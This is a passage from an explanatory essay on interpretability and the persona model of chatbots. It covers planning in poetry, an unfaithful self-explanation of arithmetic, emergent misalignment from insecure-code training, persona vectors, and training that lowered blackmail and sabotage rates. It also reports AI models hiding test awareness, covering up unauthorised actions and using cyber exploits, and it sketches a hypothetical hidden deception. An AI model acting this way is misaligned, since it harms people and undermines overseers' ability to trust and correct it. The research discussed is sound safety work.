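- Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed how likely the model was to end the line with "rabbit".
- The same change affected words in the middle of the line. The model had written "like" on the way to a comparison with a rabbit, and without the "rabbit" features it chose wording that led to "habit" instead.
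- Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a "green" feature from another poem changed the last word, but only at the line break. At any other token it had no effect.
- In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green". The model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases.

In one poem the first line ended in "light", and Claude's own second line ended in "night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, it wrote about the path of a lone white rabbit. Neither line rhymes with "light", so adding the word overrode the rhyme that a planned word normally provides. One line that the researchers count as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

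Adding a feature shows that the network's state at the line break can control the line, but not that the network normally uses that state. The suppression experiments are better evidence of normal use, because the line changed when the researchers removed a feature that was already active. The researchers also chose their labels before they measured the effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results. Their method guarantees some of the effects on other features, so they rely most on changes in what the model wrote.

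The 70 per cent figure is the share of additions that worked, not the share of poems that Claude planned. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or their tool may have missed the plan. They say the tool gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Even so, a single well-tested case refutes the claim that a network trained this way can never look beyond the next token. It doesn't refute other readings of "just next-token prediction". Claude wrote the line about the rabbit one token at a time, and the plan could affect the text only by changing the probability of each token. The result is also compatible with the training objective, because choosing "rabbit" in advance helps a network predict the words that lead up to it. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks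 failed to learn to look ahead on star-shaped maps, so next-token training doesn't always teach this ability. Claude had also been through post-training, and the experiment doesn't show which stage of training produced its planning.

### Two accounts of one sum

The same researchers found a case where the model's description of its computation differs from the computation itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. The other determined that the sum ends in 5, since the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

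We can predict how Claude will explain its arithmetic by knowing that it writes as a helpful, educated person would, because such a person would describe the method taught in school. But this doesn't help us change the arithmetic, because it doesn't identify the internal features that carry it out. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model filled in the year of an academic citation, where it had to combine a journal's volume number with the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

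### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues nevertheless argue that the character is the best guide to much of what a chatbot does. They call their account the persona selection model. During pretraining, a network learns to simulate many characters because it has to predict text by and about vast numbers of real and fictional people. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose replies users read. On this account, we should attribute beliefs and preferences to the Assistant, as we do to a character in a novel, but not necessarily to the network.

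The account also predicts the effects of training. Training the Assistant on a reply to a message should make it more like the sort of character who would reply that way. The effect can therefore spread to subjects the training didn't cover.

Some of the evidence comes from chatbots describing themselves as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. This is weak evidence for a character, because a program that only repeated common phrases from human writing might produce the same sentences.

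In a more informative experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The model had used a description of a character to produce that character's behaviour.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. At the other, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant when that serves them. In between, post-training might teach the network a simple way of switching between characters. Suppose it can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If engineers train it to deny knowing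 anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to simulate Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then deceive its users even though neither character lies, and studying the characters' honesty wouldn't reveal the deception.

One experiment tested whether a model shows preferences outside the Assistant's own replies. The researchers wrote a user message that offered one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a harmless question about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. They ended the text just before the result and let the model finish the user's sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

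If the Assistant's preferences governed only its own lines, they shouldn't have affected the coin, because the Assistant wasn't speaking. Its preferences may influence everything the network writes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think this experiment shows which explanation is right.

They also discuss mistakes that no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They explain these as the network simulating a competent character badly, as an author who knows no chemistry may write a chemist who gets things wrong. This is reasonable, but it makes the account hard to refute, because almost any reply fits if human-like replies count as evidence for the persona and strange ones count as a poor simulation of it. The account is easier to refute when it predicts the result of a training experiment in advance.

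### Insecure code and the request for it

The best-known experiments of this kind concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained this way expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples were about neither.

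In a later control, researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for it explicitly. This model did not become broadly misaligned. The result matters for choosing a level because the output procedure and the code the network learned to predict were the same in both cases. The context changed, and with it what the code implied about its author. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's program is probably malicious or incompetent, while someone who writes flawed code on request is following instructions.

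Bayes' rule makes the reasoning explicit. If $y$ is a piece of insecure code, then

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid y)}{P(\text{helpful} \mid y)} = \frac{P(y \mid \text{malicious})}{P(y \mid \text{helpful})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network starts by giving the Assistant a 1 per cent chance of being malicious and a 99 per cent chance of being helpful. A malicious programmer inserts an unrequested flaw half the time, and a helpful one does so once in a thousand times. The first ratio on the right is then 500, and a single unrequested flaw raises the probability of malice from 1 per cent to about 83 per cent. If the user asks for a flaw, both kinds of programmer supply one about equally often, so the ratio is about 1 and the probability of malice stays at about 1 per cent.

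Treating training as this sort of update is a simplification, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support a strict version of this view. For example, studies have found that a small proportion of chatbots' features don't exist in their base models, so post-training does more than choose among existing characters.

We can also explain emergent misalignment without characters. Training may strengthen a general tendency towards harmful output because this is an easier change than learning to write flawed code and nothing else. The model could then learn to be harmful only when the request for insecure code is present. Putting the same request in front of unrelated questions could test this. The bad behaviour should return if training only tied the harmful tendency to the request, whereas a model whose character had stayed helpful should answer normally.

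A general tendency towards harm can't explain every result, though. Marks and colleagues mention a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was correct in about 1880. Neither behaviour is harmful, and a nineteenth-century speaker would do both. But the network might have learned to match the date of a document rather than the character of its author, so even this result doesn't require a persona in the full sense.

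### Persona vectors

If personas are more than a convenient way of talking, something in the network should correspond to them. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found directions in the network's internal activity for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Pushing the activity along one of these directions, called persona vectors, makes the model show more of the trait. Prompts, examples in the conversation and training data can also move the activity along these directions.

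Persona vectors connect the two levels. By Yablo's and Woodward's criteria, if a trait is a good higher-level variable, then a model with the trait at a given strength should behave the same whether a prompt or a training run produced it. The finding that both act through the same direction is evidence for this conditional irrelevance. A full test would set a trait to the same strength in several ways and check that the model behaved the same each time.

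Wang and colleagues (2025) looked inside versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become misaligned after narrow training. One feature controlled the misalignment most strongly, and changing it could increase or reduce bad behaviour. The feature was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which supports the claim that training had drawn on a type of character the network already represented. Lu and colleagues similarly found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters, and it already existed in the base models, before post-training.

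This evidence is stronger for traits than for whole characters, because a vector for flattery is one variable, while a persona is a set of traits that go together. The "evil" vector also divides into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which raises the earlier problem of feature splitting. Marks and colleagues add that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find too many of them and overestimate how much of a chatbot comes from existing characters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that common methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, so labels need testing too.

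### How far good behaviour carries over

If the persona account is right, engineers should be able to improve a model's behaviour in general by improving its character. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to do this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

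| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The second and third rows resemble the experiment with insecure code. In both rows, the AI in the training examples refuses to do wrong, but in the third it explains its reasons more fully. To get these fuller explanations, the researchers gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions, such as to be open and to respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. Training on similar actions with better reasons had a much larger effect.

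In the last row, the AI advises someone who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, but never faces a dilemma itself. This training worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test. It also led to better results on a separate, broader set of automated checks for bad behaviour, whereas training directly on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on checks unlike the training. The reasons seem to have mattered here too. Misbehaviour was 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the document describing the character Anthropic wants it to have.

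In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one dilemma when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. A persona account would predict this if the safety training had mainly shaped a character called Claude. But the rate of misbehaviour was still quite high when the AI was called Claude.

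Lindsey (December 2026) gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also noted that Claude and other AI systems had used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

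The two sources conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues' own first attempt generalised poorly, and they did better only after working hard on their training data. Their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are weaker than the models of late 2026, and they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. Their success shows that training can change behaviour well beyond the situations it covers, but Lindsey's remark indicates that developers can't count on this.

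Narrow results are still awkward for the persona account. If a few thousand lines of insecure code can change a whole character, thousands of examples of good behaviour should be able to as well, yet they often fail to. Bayes' rule suggests why. A character who refuses to blackmail anyone because it is wrong would produce the same refusals in training as a character who refuses only in scenes like the training ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and no number of refusals will favour the first character. An answer that explains why blackmail is wrong is more likely to come from the first character, which fits the results in the table.

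However, this explanation came after the results. Because it can explain both wide and narrow effects, it predicts neither unless researchers specify beforehand which characters the network can represent and what probability it assigns to each. Persona vectors could help, because researchers can use them to measure how far a set of examples moves a network towards or away from a trait, and then predict its behaviour.

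Another problem, reported by Kutasov and colleagues, is that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. The gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5. Marks and colleagues' distinction between a network and its character allows for such a gap, but the gap means that a model can learn a detailed description of a character without fully adopting it.

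### Choosing a level in practice

If researchers could explain a model's whole computation, they might not need personas. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards this. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, and on describing models at several levels of abstraction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had already announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

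In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If this is right, researchers may not have to re-describe a network in terms of features before studying it. But understanding the parts of a system doesn't by itself explain the whole, as Jonas and Kording found when they studied a microprocessor.

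According to Lindsey, translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such method. One copy of a language model turns a list of numbers from inside the network into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't written this down. The researchers confirmed such findings with independent methods.

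The descriptions need this checking because training doesn't directly reward them for being true or easy to understand. In principle, the two copies could learn wording that allows a good reconstruction but misleads a human reader. The method also doesn't show how the network arrived at its state. In Marr's terms, it describes a representation without the steps that use it. Someone who only wants to know whether a model has detected a test may not need those steps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe early results from another tool for reading the concepts represented in a model's middle layers. In their tests, it identified intermediate steps in reasoning more reliably than its predecessor.

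Internal activity isn't always more informative than the text. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activity and asked them to predict how edits to a prompt would change its behaviour. The agents did no better than others that had only read the conversation. But the conversation may not show at all what a model has noticed and not mentioned. Lindsey expects questions about these unmentioned observations to become more important, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

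Developers therefore have reason to use different levels for different jobs. When choosing training examples, they can ask what character the examples imply, since this explains why insecure code had a different effect when the request for it was harmless. They should then test the model in situations unlike the training, because its character may not have changed as much as they hoped. To stop attacks that insert words into the Assistant's turn, they need to consider how the model produces its output and control who can add to the text. To catch a model that conceals something, they have to look at its internal activity. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn this activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
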